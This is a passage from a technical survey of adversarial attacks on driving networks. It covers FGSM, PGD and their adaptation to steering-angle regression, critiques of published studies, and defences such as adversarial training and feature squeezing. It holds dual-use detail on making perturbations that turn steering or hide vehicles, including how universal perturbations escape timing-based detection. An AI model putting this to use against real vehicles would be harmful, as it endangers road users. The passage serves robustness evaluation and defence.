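We can estimate the size of this effect for a step of size ε. Half the time, a pixel starts on the side the step moves it towards, and clipping leaves its total change at ε. Otherwise, its total change is uniformly distributed between 0 and ε. The mean squared change is ½ε² + ½(ε²/3) = ⅔ε², so the perturbation has about 82% of the L2 length of an FGSM perturbation.

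Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty that keeps the gradients around each image aligned. It avoided the collapse at larger perturbation budgets but tripled the computation needed for FGSM training. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% robust accuracy, while ten-step PGD training reached 50.48%.

*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) offers another explanation, that the random start helps the network recover once overfitting has begun. In one experiment, FGSM training had no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robustness collapsed. Robustness collapsed and recovered several times, and the network still ended up robust, whereas training with random starts alone overfitted after about 15,000 batches. This is good evidence that random starts aren't necessary, but it doesn't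 establish how they help when they do.

The result of de Jorge and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the length argument. Their method, N-FGSM, adds noise of up to 2ε to each pixel, takes a full FGSM step from there and doesn't clip the result back to the box. By the same kind of estimate, the mean squared change is (4/3)ε² + ε² = (7/3)ε², which makes the perturbation about 1.5 times as long as that of FGSM. The gradient step alone is as long as in FGSM. Yet in their tests N-FGSM avoided the collapse, matched or beat GradAlign with a third of the compute, and left a loss surface without the sharp peak. The team suggests that strong noise smooths the loss during training. Shorter perturbations therefore can't be necessary to avoid the collapse, though they may still help when the noise is weak.

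N-FGSM training can fail at large perturbations. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tested it on CIFAR-100 with AutoAttack. At a perturbation size of 8/255, its accuracy under attack was 22.68%, close to the 23.78% of ten-step PGD training. At 32/255 it fell to 0.00%, while PGD training kept 4.13%. The cause of the collapse is still under study. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes it to a drift in the network's weights.

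### Robust accuracy in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveys the 98 CIFAR-10 networks published between 2018 and 2024 that are on RobustBench with a budget of 8/255. Their average robust accuracy is 53.44%. The best one classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, about 30 percentage points higher than that of the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues. Bunzel's chart captions give a maximum of 64%, but *Auto-ART* lists a network at 70.69%, so the captions are probably wrong.

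Even the best network on that list therefore fails on a quarter of small, simple photographs when each pixel value may change by about 3% of its range. Robustness also reduces accuracy on clean images, where the 98 networks average 7.6 percentage points less than ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design. On ImageNet, where the pictures are closer to what a car's camera records, the average robust accuracy is 46.69% when pixel values may change by half as much.

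## Turning the attack on a steering angle

FGSM and PGD need only a loss and its gradient, so they also work on a network that predicts a steering angle. A steering prediction can be wrong by any amount, whereas a classifier's label is either right or wrong, so the evaluator has to decide how large a change counts as an error. The choice of loss can also determine whether the attack pushes the steering to one side, to either side, or not at all.

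### A deviation threshold in place of a class boundary

Regression means predicting a number instead of a class. If f(x) is the predicted angle, Deng and colleagues count an attack as successful when

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| > 0.3

They give two reasons for setting the deviation threshold at 0.3. The success rates of all five attacks they tested begin to fall once the threshold reaches 0.3, and a path drawn on a road image with a deviation of 0.3 clearly turns the wrong way. The argument from success rates is partly circular, since it bases the threshold on what the attacks can achieve. The drawn path assumes that the deviation lasts, but one frame of the recordings covers only a twentieth of a second. A better reason for choosing 0.3 is that it is about three times the root-mean-square error of their models, so ordinary prediction errors seldom reach it.

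*AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on complete driving systems, calls this success criterion restrictive because it ignores whether the deviation leads to a traffic violation. Any threshold applied to recorded images has this limitation, but reporting several thresholds at least shows how the success rate depends on the choice. Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) use four in *UniAda*, from 3.5 to 28 degrees. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu and Ruan (2021) instead count an attack as successful if it changes the steering more than random noise does, which is a low bar because random noise hardly changes a network's output.

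Deng and colleagues apply the threshold to the change from the model's own clean output, so an attack can count as successful even if it makes the steering more accurate. If the clean output is 0.10 and the human driver chose 0.45, a shift of 0.35 to the right passes the threshold and makes the prediction exactly correct.

Chernikova and colleagues measure error against the driver's steering angle and report how many times larger the attack makes the squared error. This ratio depends heavily on the clean prediction's error. A shift of 0.15 away from the driver's angle multiplies the squared error by 72 if the clean error was 0.02, but by 3 if it was 0.2. In their printed example, the prediction moves from −4.25 to −2.25 degrees. With their scaling factor of 1/25, that is a change of 0.08, about a quarter of the shift Deng and colleagues require.

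### Attacks that look for a boundary

Two well-known attacks on classifiers depend on a class boundary. DeepFool, from 2016, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from 2017, minimises

‖δ‖₂ + c · max(z_other − z_t, −λ)

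where z_t is the logit of the target class, z_other is the highest logit among the other classes, λ sets how confident the wrong answer must be, and c balances the two terms. A steering network with one output has no competing logits and no label that could change. Deng and colleagues left both attacks out for this reason, saying that they cannot be adapted to regression.

That is too strong, because a chosen deviation can serve as the missing boundary. Meng, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems*, replaced the logit term of the Carlini-Wagner attack with

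max(f(x) + t − f(x + δ), 0)

which is positive until the output has risen by the target amount t and zero from then on. Their models estimated drowsiness or reaction time from recordings of brain activity. Nearly every attack raised the output by the required 0.2, while random noise of similar size never did. The models were small (ridge regression and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units), so the result shows that the adaptation works but says little about driving networks.

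DeepFool adapts just as easily. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive its step for a general norm. If we put the boundary at a deviation of t, their formula gives the smallest L∞ perturbation that reaches it on a linear model:

ε = t / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

Here g is the gradient of the predicted angle with respect to the image. If the absolute values of its entries sum to 5, shifting the angle by 0.3 requires changing each pixel value by 0.06, or about 15 of the 255 brightness steps.

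Others have drawn boundaries on the steering scale. Chernikova and colleagues sorted the scaled angles into "left" (below −0.15), "straight" and "right" (above 0.15), trained classifiers on these labels and ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on them. Wu and Ruan built a universal perturbation with a DeepFool-style loop that looks for the smallest change that flips the sign of the output, so their boundary is at zero, or straight ahead.

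Fixed boundaries like these fit steering poorly. Moving the output from 0.01 to −0.01 flips the sign but does no harm, and moving it from 0.2 to 0.8 changes neither the sign nor the class. Balda and colleagues point out that regression has no natural margin, so the attacker tries to change the output as much as possible.

### One gradient, two directions

Suppose the loss depends on the image only through the predicted angle, so that we can write it as J(f(x)). The chain rule then gives

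∇xJ = J′(f(x)) · ∇f(x)

where J′ is the slope of the loss as the angle changes. This slope is a single number, the same for every pixel. It can stretch, shrink or reverse ∇f, but it can't alter the relative sizes of the entries. For the squared error (f(x) − y)², for example, the slope is 2(f(x) − y), twice the error of the prediction.

FGSM keeps only the signs, so its perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(J′) · sign(∇f(x))

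Whatever the loss, the attack has only two possible results other than no change. One raises the predicted angle, steering right, and the other lowers it, steering left, since negative angles are left turns. To a first approximation, the angle changes by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) either way. An L2 attack has the same two options, but it scales ∇f to length ε instead of taking its signs.

A classifier's loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of all the logits, and the weights depend on the loss, so an attacker can get quite different perturbations by changing the loss. This is part of why replacing cross-entropy with the DLR loss lowered classifiers' robust accuracy so much. An attack on a single steering output can't gain from changing the loss in this way.

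The same argument applies at every step of PGD. The loss determines only whether the next step raises or lowers the angle, and the current image determines the rest of the step. If two losses always push the angle in the same direction, fixed-step PGD from the same start produces identical perturbations with both.

### How the driver's label picks the side

If the loss is the squared error between the predicted angle f(x) and the human driver's angle y, its slope with respect to f(x) has the same sign as f(x) − y. The attack therefore pushes the steering further in whichever direction the clean prediction already errs, however small that error is.

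Suppose the clean output is 0.10, the absolute gradient entries sum to 5 and the budget is 0.03. The predicted shift is then 0.15 in either direction. If the driver chose 0.12, the clean error is −0.02, so FGSM lowers the output to −0.05. If the driver chose 0.08, the clean error is +0.02, so FGSM raises the output to 0.25. Lowering the label by 0.04 therefore changes the perturbed prediction from a slight left to a clear right.

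That difference is well below the usual error of around 0.1 for the models Deng and colleagues trained, and probably within the ordinary variation of human driving. Wu and Ruan note that the same experienced driver may steer differently in the same circumstances. The direction of the attack can therefore switch from frame to frame of a recorded drive for reasons unrelated to the network's weaknesses.

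If the goal is to maximise the error relative to the label, and the network is close to linear, FGSM moves the steering angle in the right direction. Moving away from the label gives an error of 0.17, while moving the other way would give 0.13. FGSM can pick the wrong direction when the angle can be shifted further one way than the other. On a road with an exit on the right, for example, the attack might be able to shift the angle by only 0.15 to the left but by 0.40 to the right. With a label of 0.12, FGSM goes left, so the evaluator records a shift of 0.15 and misses the larger error to the right.

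Random starts are unlikely to fix this. A restart can switch direction only if its starting point moves the output past the label, a distance of 0.02. If the influence is spread evenly over the 49,152 values of a 128 by 128 image, a random point in the box typically moves the output by only about 0.0004. If only 500 values had influence, the typical change would be about 0.004. Even then, twenty restarts would almost certainly all push the output left.

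The label may also become wrong if the perturbation changes the scene. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018), which attacks regression models by maximising squared error within an L∞ budget, assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the true answer. This is reasonable for faint changes to a road image, but doubtful once the budget is large enough to hide a lane marking.

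### A gradient of exactly zero

An attacker without labels might use the model's own clean output as the reference and maximise (f(x + δ) − f(x))², the square of the deviation that the threshold measures. But at the clean image the two outputs are equal, so every entry of the loss gradient is exactly zero. FGSM therefore returns the image unchanged, and PGD started at the clean image stays there however many steps it takes.

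An evaluator who overlooks this could wrongly report that a steering model is perfectly robust. The failure resembles gradient masking, but it comes from the loss, which multiplies the network's gradient ∇f by zero even when ∇f is large and accurate.

Balda and colleagues describe this failure for regression in general. They fix it by computing the gradient at a random point near the clean image, as PGD with a random start does. The random point moves the output slightly to one side, and the attack then pushes it further in the same direction. A change of 0.0004 is enough here because there is no error on the clean image to overcome.

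A random start weakens a one-step attack. If each pixel starts at a random point in the box, moves by ε and is clipped back into the box, it ends on average three quarters of the way to its limit. In the example above, this reduces the predicted shift from 0.15 to about 0.11. PGD with enough steps recovers the lost shift.

Each run still explores only one side. If left and right are equally likely, all R runs go the same way with probability 2 · (1/2)ᴿ, so they try both sides with probability

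1 − 2^(1−R)

If each random start is equally likely to lead left or right, the chance of trying both sides is zero for one run, 50% for two, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. The two sides may not be equally likely if the output is curved near the clean image. When nine starts in ten lead to the right, ten runs have only a 65% chance of trying the left.

A simpler method is to drop the squared error and run the attack twice, first maximising f(x + δ) and then minimising it. This always covers both steering directions, and neither run needs a label or a random start. For FGSM, one gradient is enough for both runs, because the two perturbations differ only in sign. The evaluator then checks both images and keeps the worse result.

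| Loss and reference | Slope at the clean image | Predicted output after one FGSM step |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, label 0.12 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Squared error, label 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Squared error, clean output 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Output itself, one run each way | 1 and −1 | 0.25 and −0.05 |

Running the attack once in each direction is the steering counterpart of the multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues, and it has the same guarantee if f is linear throughout the budget. A real network's output may have several peaks on each side, so random restarts are still useful within each direction, but the attack shouldn't rely on them to choose the direction.

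### The published steering losses

Researchers have attacked steering networks with several losses, most of which avoid both problems. In the table, s is the shift f(x + δ) − f(x), and d is +1 for an attack to the right and −1 for an attack to the left.

| Source | Objective | Direction | Needs a recorded label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Ruan | maximise d · f(x + δ) | attacker chooses | no |
| Deng and colleagues | minimise the loss between f(x + δ) and f(x) + Δ | attacker chooses, by the sign of Δ | no |
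| Zhang and colleagues | minimise (1/β) · exp(−d · s/β) | attacker chooses | no |
| Chernikova and colleagues | minimise ‖δ‖₂ − c · (f(x + δ) − y)² | sign of the clean error | yes |

Wu and Ruan use the simplest form of the two-direction attack, differentiating the model's output directly. They do this because a car that is driving itself has no human label to compare with. They treat the model's output on the clean input as correct, arguing that an inaccurate model would fail without any attack.

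The shifted target of Deng and colleagues also works without a label. The output for the clean image is a distance Δ from the target, so the gradient isn't zero. The attack pushes the output towards the target and reverses if it overshoots, so the target's position matters. Their optimisation attack adds the L2 norm of the perturbation to this loss. If the loss is squared error, the minimum then always falls slightly short of the target. Squared error is flat exactly at the target, so shrinking the perturbation a little lowers the norm while barely raising the error.

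Deng and colleagues use the same symbol Δ for the target shift and the success threshold. If that is taken literally, an attack that fully converged would never count as a success. But most of their attacks succeeded, and the one on the road image shown in the paper moved the output by 0.309, so their program probably set the target, or stopped, just beyond 0.3. An evaluator who uses this loss should set the target well past the threshold.

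The objective of Chernikova and colleagues has no target to stop at. For large perturbations, the squared error grows faster than the norm, so the attack can keep going until it reaches the limits of the pixel values or the network's output stops changing. Close to the clean image, the norm can win instead. Treating the network as linear there, the attack gains nothing from a small step unless

2c · |f(x) − y| · ‖∇f‖₂ > 1

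Chernikova and colleagues settled on c = 100. With a clean error of 0.02, the gradient would then need a length of at least 0.25 for the search to leave the clean image. In the example above, with the influence spread evenly, its length is only about 0.02, so a search that starts at the clean image stays there. The images the model predicts best may therefore look the most robust because of the loss. If the attacker replaces the label with the clean output, the left side of the condition is zero for every image.

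In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020) avoid the label with an unsigned loss, θ − |f(φ(x)) − f(x)|, where θ is the desired deviation and φ is a neural network that adds fog to the image. The loss doesn't distinguish left from right. The absolute value also has a kink at zero deviation, where an ordinary pixel attack would have no clear direction, but their attack doesn't start there because φ adds fog. Foggy images can differ greatly from the originals in pixel values, so they replace the pixel budget with the requirement that a person would still steer the same way.

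The exponential loss of Zhang and colleagues has a non-zero slope at the clean image and always pushes the steering angle in the chosen direction. On a single image with one output, fixed-step L∞ PGD would therefore give the same perturbation with this loss as with Wu and Ruan's. The choice of loss matters when one universal perturbation has to work on many images, because the attack then sums their gradients, and the loss determines how much each one counts.

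With the plain output, every image has equal weight. Squared deviation from the clean output gives an image shifted by 0.2 four times the weight of one shifted by 0.05, so the attack concentrates on images it has already moved. The exponential loss gives more weight to images that have shifted less. This preference is mild at β = 2, the setting Zhang and colleagues use. If the loss measures the angle in radians, an image already shifted by half a radian, about 29 degrees, still has 78% of the weight of an unshifted one.

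Zhang and colleagues also keep the sign when they measure success, so a shift to the left counts against an attack meant to steer right. They suggest that DeepBillboard, an earlier attack that updates its perturbation using the absolute steering error, sometimes steered the wrong way because it ignored the sign.

Their networks predict acceleration as well as steering, so the two-direction result no longer holds. The loss gradient becomes a weighted sum of two gradients, and changing those weights can change the sign for individual pixels. Balda and colleagues show that for a network with several outputs, finding the L∞ perturbation that moves the outputs furthest is NP-hard even when the network is treated as linear, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

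## What the attacks did to driving models on recorded images

With a large enough perturbation budget, white-box attacks caused large errors in the output of most driving models on recorded images. How much the choice of attack contributed is less clear, because few researchers tested FGSM and iterative attacks with the same loss and budget. Most of the evidence comes from studies before 2025, which used small research networks, so their success rates are not estimates for current cars.

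### Large ratios, small angles

In 2019, Chernikova and colleagues attacked a copy of Epoch on 100 images, using an optimisation attack instead of FGSM or PGD. The attack multiplied the squared error by 2.43 on the median image, by more than 20 on a tenth of the images and by 69 at most.

These ratios are large mainly because the clean errors were tiny. The squared error never exceeded 0.002 on a clean image or 0.014 on an attacked one. Those limits correspond to absolute errors of 0.045 and 0.118, so the attack can't have moved any prediction by more than their sum, 0.163. None of the 100 images would have counted as a success at the threshold of 0.3 that Deng and colleagues used a year later. The image with the ratio of 69 must have had a clean absolute error of at most 0.014, or about a third of a degree if one unit is 25 degrees.

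The sample also looks unrepresentative. The model's mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.03, fifteen times its largest error on the 100 images before the attack. If both figures use the same scale, the model's typical error without an attack (0.17) was larger than its worst error under attack.

The caption for the printed example with a 2-degree shift gives a squared error of 0.05 after the attack. This exceeds the stated maximum of 0.014, and the caption is probably wrong. The example's clean squared error is 0.0016, so its clean error is 0.04. Adding a shift of 0.08 gives 0.12, whose square is 0.014.

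The perturbations were so small that they might be lost when the images are saved in an ordinary file format. Their median L2 norm was 0.05, or about a seventeenth of a brightness step per pixel value if spread evenly over all 49,152 values. Rounding to whole steps could erase most of the perturbation, and an attacker who passes off altered images as the camera's own would probably have to round them.

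### Five attacks with five different budgets

Deng and colleagues attacked Epoch, DAVE-2 and a version of the image classifier VGG16 adapted to predict steering. The table gives the attacks' success rates at the threshold of 0.3.

| Attack | Epoch | DAVE-2 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative targeted FGSM | 59.2% | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| Optimisation | 91.2% | 99.3% | 95.8% |
| Optimisation, universal | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
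| AdvGAN | 100% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| AdvGAN, universal | 99.8% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

AdvGAN trains a second network, called a generator, to turn a road image into an adversarial example that still looks natural. In the published example, the perturbations resembled lane markings, which suggests that the generator had learned which parts of the image control the steering.

Iterative targeted FGSM is close to PGD without a random start. It took five steps with ε = 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, while AdvGAN could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, thirty times as much. If 0.01 was the size of each step instead of the overall limit, five steps could add up to 0.05, a sixth of AdvGAN's limit. The optimisation attack had no fixed limit. It used the Adam optimiser, which changes each value by roughly its learning rate per step, so 100 steps at a rate of 0.005 could change a pixel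 value by about 0.5.

Deng and colleagues attribute the low success rates of iterative targeted FGSM to the fact that it only adds the signs of gradients, but its smaller budget could explain them equally well. If a model is linear within the budget, shifting its steering output by 0.3 with ε = 0.01 requires gradient entries whose absolute values sum to at least 30. On an image where they sum to 15, the same attack would fail at ε = 0.01 and succeed at 0.02. The table therefore doesn't show that sign-based attacks are weak against steering models.

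### Are more complex models safer?

VGG16 was the largest of the three networks and resisted iterative targeted FGSM best. Deng and colleagues concluded that complex models are more resilient and recommended them for cars with enough computing power.

Their own results show no steady trend with model size. Epoch has more than five times as many weights as DAVE-2 (33.6 million against 6.3 million), yet it failed almost twice as often under iterative targeted FGSM. Epoch was the most resistant to the optimisation attack, followed by VGG16. The other three attacks succeeded so often on all three models that their success rates barely differ from model to model.

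Chernikova and colleagues had also suggested that more complex models are harder to attack. They computed 600 targeted attacks from 300 images on their Epoch and DAVE-2 classifiers, which predict left, straight or right. Every attack on Epoch succeeded with a perturbation whose L2 norm was at most 0.82, while success on every DAVE-2 attack required norms of up to 121. A perturbation that large, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel value by more than half the full brightness range, so the hardest images must have needed very visible changes.

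In that study, however, the copy of DAVE-2 had 467 million weights and the copy of Epoch had 25 million. DAVE-2 was harder to fool than Epoch with a limited perturbation in both studies, although it was the larger network in one and the smaller in the other, so the number of weights can't explain both results.

The size of the input gradients may matter more than the size of the network. Their size depends on preprocessing and training as well as on the network's design, and small gradients can be a sign of gradient masking instead of real robustness. To test the claim about complexity, researchers would need to train several sizes of the same design to similar accuracy and raise the perturbation budget until each one failed.

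### Transfer between driving models

Attacks succeeded much less often than in the white-box setting when Deng and colleagues applied perturbations computed on one model to another. Across three attacks and six source-target pairs of models, success rates ranged from 0.1% to 30.0% and averaged about 4%. Ordinary AdvGAN never exceeded 2.5%.

The team reports that examples computed on VGG16 transferred best. That finding depends on one result, the 30.0% that the universal optimisation attack achieved from VGG16 to DAVE-2. The other five results from VGG16 average 1.5%, less than the 5.0% average for attacks computed on DAVE-2.

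Deng and colleagues advise manufacturers to keep their models' details secret, and suggest that steering models may share fewer weaknesses than classifiers do. The evidence for both points is thin. They counted a transferred attack with a shift of 0.29 as a complete failure, and they didn't use momentum or compute perturbations on several models at once, both of which greatly improved transfer between classifiers. They also left out iterative targeted FGSM because they assumed it would need the car's own model in real time, but an attacker could run it on a substitute model instead.

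Zhang and colleagues also found weak transfer for all three attacks they compared, using models that are much more alike. They computed universal perturbations on CILRS, a network that outputs steering and acceleration, and applied them to CILR, which has almost the same design but doesn't predict the car's speed. Each attack was designed to fool the source model, so this study also tested ordinary attacks, not the best available transfer attacks.

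### A budget that hardly mattered

In *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022), Nadella, Barua and colleagues ran both FGSM and PGD on steering networks. Their main model was ResNet32, a convolutional network with about 20 million weights, trained on a public collection of some 97,000 road images. Its mean squared error without an attack was 0.053. The last column of the table converts the errors under attack to typical angles, assuming the angles are in radians, as the team states.

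| Attack on ResNet32 | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 0.214 | 27° |
| FGSM, ε = 3 | 0.336 | 33° |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 4.763 | 125° |
| PGD, ε = 3 | 5.853 | 139° |

PGD looks far stronger than FGSM here, but raising the budget ε by a factor of 300 increased PGD's typical error by about a tenth, which is suspiciously little.

No pixel scale makes both budgets sensible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε = 3 lets the attacker replace the whole picture. If they run from 0 to 255, ε = 0.01 is a hundredth of one brightness step, and such a small change seems very unlikely to turn the steering by 125 degrees.

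Several things could make PGD's result almost independent of ε:

- The step size and number of steps may have been so small that the attack never reached even the smaller limit.
- The program may not have enforced ε for PGD, so that both runs made similarly large changes.
- The output may already have been near the highest error the network can produce at ε = 0.01.

The second possibility would also explain the large gap between PGD and FGSM. The preprint doesn't report the number of steps, the step size, the norm, the pixel scale, the number of test images or whether PGD used a random start, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. A run with ε = 0 would have been an easy check, because it must return the clean error of 0.053 if the program enforces the budget.

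The team's second model, ResNet26, shows the same pattern on about 10,800 images from Udacity's simulator. PGD's mean squared error was 9.464 at ε = 0.5 and 9.636 at ε = 0.7, which correspond to typical errors of about 176 and 178 degrees. The simulator's steering limit is reportedly 25 degrees to either side. A car would reduce such a command to its limit, so these errors exaggerate PGD's possible effect on steering.

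Nadella and colleagues tested whether attention modules, which give more weight to the most important parts of an image, make steering networks more robust. Adding them reduced ResNet32's error under PGD at ε = 0.01 by 46%, from 4.763 to 2.581, but the typical error was still about 92 degrees. A network that far off is no safer in practice, and without the attack settings it is unclear whether the improvement would hold against a stronger attack.

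### The distance to the car in front

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked Supercombo, the network in comma.ai's openpilot, a driver-assistance system in production use. Supercombo detects lanes and vehicles and plans the car's controls from camera images. The team used recorded driving videos and changed only the part of each frame that showed the vehicle ahead, then measured how far the network's estimate of the distance to that vehicle moved from its estimate on the unaltered frames.

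| Average error by distance | 0–20 m | 20–40 m | 40–60 m | 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.30 m | 0.01 m | 0.03 m | 0.14 m |
| FGSM | 18.34 m | 4.25 m | 3.92 m | 4.65 m |
| Auto-PGD | 34.45 m | 8.43 m | 8.11 m | 8.49 m |
| CAP-Attack | 29.62 m | 6.73 m | 6.42 m | 6.83 m |

Positive errors make the vehicle ahead seem farther away than it is. With Auto-PGD's average error, a car 15 metres ahead would appear to be 49 metres away, so a system that relied on this estimate might brake too late. CAP-Attack, which carries its perturbation from one frame to the next so it can run in real time, did almost as much harm as Auto-PGD.

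Auto-PGD caused 1.8 to 2.1 times as much error as FGSM, depending on the distance range. Such a steady ratio suggests that repeated steps give a real advantage, but Chen and colleagues don't report the budget, the number of steps or the attack loss. If Auto-PGD had a larger budget, that would explain some of its advantage.

All the attacks did the most harm at close range. The team suggests this is because a nearby vehicle fills more of the image. Under an L∞ limit, changing more pixels can have a larger total effect. But a vehicle at 10 metres covers about 25 times as many pixels as one at 50 metres, while the errors grew only four- or fivefold, so the effect per pixel must have been smaller up close.

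These averages use signed errors, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The attacks clearly pushed the estimate one way, but noise could have caused larger errors in both directions on individual frames and still averaged 0.30 metres.

### When the stronger attack did less harm

Chen and colleagues also attacked YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, set up to find only stop signs. They measured mAP50, a score that reflects both missed and false detections. It counts a sign as found if the predicted box overlaps the true one well enough. Recall is the share of signs the detector found.

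| Attack | mAP50 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 70.5% | 63.1% |
| FGSM | 72.7% | 61.0% |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1% | 89.3% |
| RP2 (designed for physical signs) | 89.0% | 83.8% |

On this task, Auto-PGD did far less damage than FGSM, and random noise did about as much as FGSM. On the distance task, the model's average error under FGSM was about 60 times its average error under noise.

The attack's objective is a likely cause. Auto-PGD finds perturbations that raise a chosen loss, which hides signs only if that loss rises when the detector misses them. Its standard losses compare the correct class with wrong ones, but a single-class detector has no wrong class. To hide a sign, an attacker needs to lower the detector's confidence in every candidate box that covers it. If the loss measures something else, running more steps does not correct the mismatch.

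The comparison with noise suggests the same thing. A well-aimed gradient should do much more harm than random changes of similar size, so if the two perturbations were similar in size, FGSM's effect may have come mostly from the size of its step rather than its direction. But the noise or the FGSM step may have been larger than Auto-PGD's perturbation. The team could have separated these explanations by comparing the loss each attack reached. If Auto-PGD reached a higher loss than FGSM while hiding fewer signs, the problem would be the objective, and if it reached a lower loss, the problem would be its budget or settings.

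### Steering and speed together

The clearest comparison of one-step and multi-step attacks is in *UniAda*, which Zhang and colleagues published in a journal in 2024 and as a preprint in 2026. They used seven simulated and seven real driving clips of 15 to 66 images each. The perturbation budget was 2 out of 255 for the simulated clips and 5 out of 255 for the real ones. The goal of every attack was to make the car steer right and accelerate.

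FGSM and UniEqual used the same loss and budget, and both gave steering and acceleration equal weight. FGSM computed a separate one-step perturbation for each image, while UniEqual took many small steps to find one universal perturbation for a whole clip. UniAda is a version of UniEqual that adjusts the weights during the search so that neither steering nor acceleration dominates.

| Average error | FGSM | UniEqual | UniAda |
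|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS, steering | 1.0° | 22.2° | 29.2° |
| CILRS, speed | 10.8 km/h | 21.9 km/h | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR, steering | 0.7° | 22.6° | 25.6° |
| CILR, speed | 7.4 km/h | 17.4 km/h | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer, steering | 1.1° | 3.1° | 3.5° |
| MotionTransformer, speed | −0.4 km/h | 1.1 km/h | 11.0 km/h |

A universal perturbation normally has the harder task, because it must work on every image in the clip. It is also allowed on each image separately, so the best separate perturbations would serve the shared goal at least as well. On CILRS and CILR, FGSM's search failed to find perturbations within its budget that would have caused large errors.

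Success rates show the same gap. On CILRS, FGSM moved the steering by more than 3.5 degrees on 4.0% of images and never by more than 14 degrees. UniEqual moved it by more than 3.5 degrees on 83.4% of images and by more than 14 degrees on 57.9%.

FGSM may have done so badly on steering partly because it targeted steering and acceleration at once. If the acceleration part of the combined gradient is much larger, it determines most of the signs, and the steering contributions largely cancel. A plot of UniAda's progress on one clip fits this explanation. With equal weights at the start, the acceleration error rose quickly while the steering hardly changed. The steering error grew only after the weights had shifted, whereas FGSM stops after the first step. Zhang and colleagues didn't run FGSM on steering alone, so the 22-fold gap on CILRS probably overstates the benefit of many steps for a steering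 attack.

On speed, where FGSM's gradient seems to have been better aimed, UniEqual caused about twice as much error as FGSM on CILRS and CILR. This is close to the ratio Chen and colleagues found for distance. The speed figures need some caution, because the team converted them to km/h from the networks' acceleration commands.

MotionTransformer, the only model tested on real images, was much harder to manipulate. FGSM made it slow down instead of speeding up on three of the seven clips. The model also uses optical flow, a record of how parts of the image move between frames, which the attacks left unchanged. Its resistance may come more from this second input than from any robustness in how the network processes camera images.

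Zhang and colleagues computed each universal perturbation on the frames of a clip and tested it on those same frames. They didn't measure whether it also works on new frames, as an attacker on the road would need it to.

### Defences, and what they were tested against

Deng and colleagues tried four defences. One was adversarial training, in which they added stored adversarial examples from one attack to the training data and retrained the model. Training on iterative targeted FGSM reduced that attack's success rate from 59.2% to 39.3% on Epoch, from 31.8% to 12.0% on DAVE-2 and from 16.2% to 5.8% on VGG16. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time, whichever examples they trained the model on.

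Defensive distillation trains a new model to copy the original model's output and the values in its last hidden layer. On Epoch, it cut the success rate of iterative targeted FGSM from about 60% to nearly 10%. It also helped against the optimisation attack, but not against the other three attacks. Deng and colleagues attribute the improvement to smoother gradients, so it could be gradient masking. An attack with a larger budget and more steps would be a better test.

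The other two defences try to detect an attack while the car is running:

- Monitoring the car's computer can reveal the extra work of computing a perturbation. Iterative targeted FGSM added 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per image and the optimisation attack 0.10 to 0.24 seconds, while a new frame arrives every 0.05 seconds. Universal perturbations added almost no delay, so monitoring can't detect them this way.
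- Feature squeezing simplifies the image, by using fewer brightness levels or by smoothing it, and raises an alarm if the predicted angle changes too much. At the best setting it detected 78% of attacks and gave false alarms on 5% of clean images, which at 20 frames per second is about one per second.

No attack in the study tried to evade feature squeezing. Deng and colleagues left out a known method for this because it took 20 to 30 seconds per image on MNIST, too slow for a moving car. Speed wouldn't matter for a universal perturbation, which the attacker can compute in advance.

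Chen and colleagues reported much better results from retraining. The table gives their average distance errors within 20 metres. A dash means they didn't report how a model trained on one kind of example performed against that same kind.

| Defence | Noise | FGSM | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 m | 18.34 m | 34.45 m | 29.62 m |
| Median blurring | −0.02 m | 17.60 m | 25.57 m | 25.55 m |
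| Fewer brightness levels | 1.66 m | 19.47 m | 28.87 m | 28.17 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 4.51 m | 4.62 m | 5.04 m | 4.73 m |
| Repair with a diffusion model | −1.06 m | 6.60 m | 4.98 m | 8.42 m |
| Trained on noise | – | 4.21 m | 7.43 m | 5.90 m |
| Trained on FGSM | −0.06 m | – | 16.83 m | 12.51 m |
| Trained on Auto-PGD | −0.09 m | 2.92 m | – | 6.50 m |
| Trained on a mixture | 0.25 m | 4.17 m | 5.84 m | 4.89 m |

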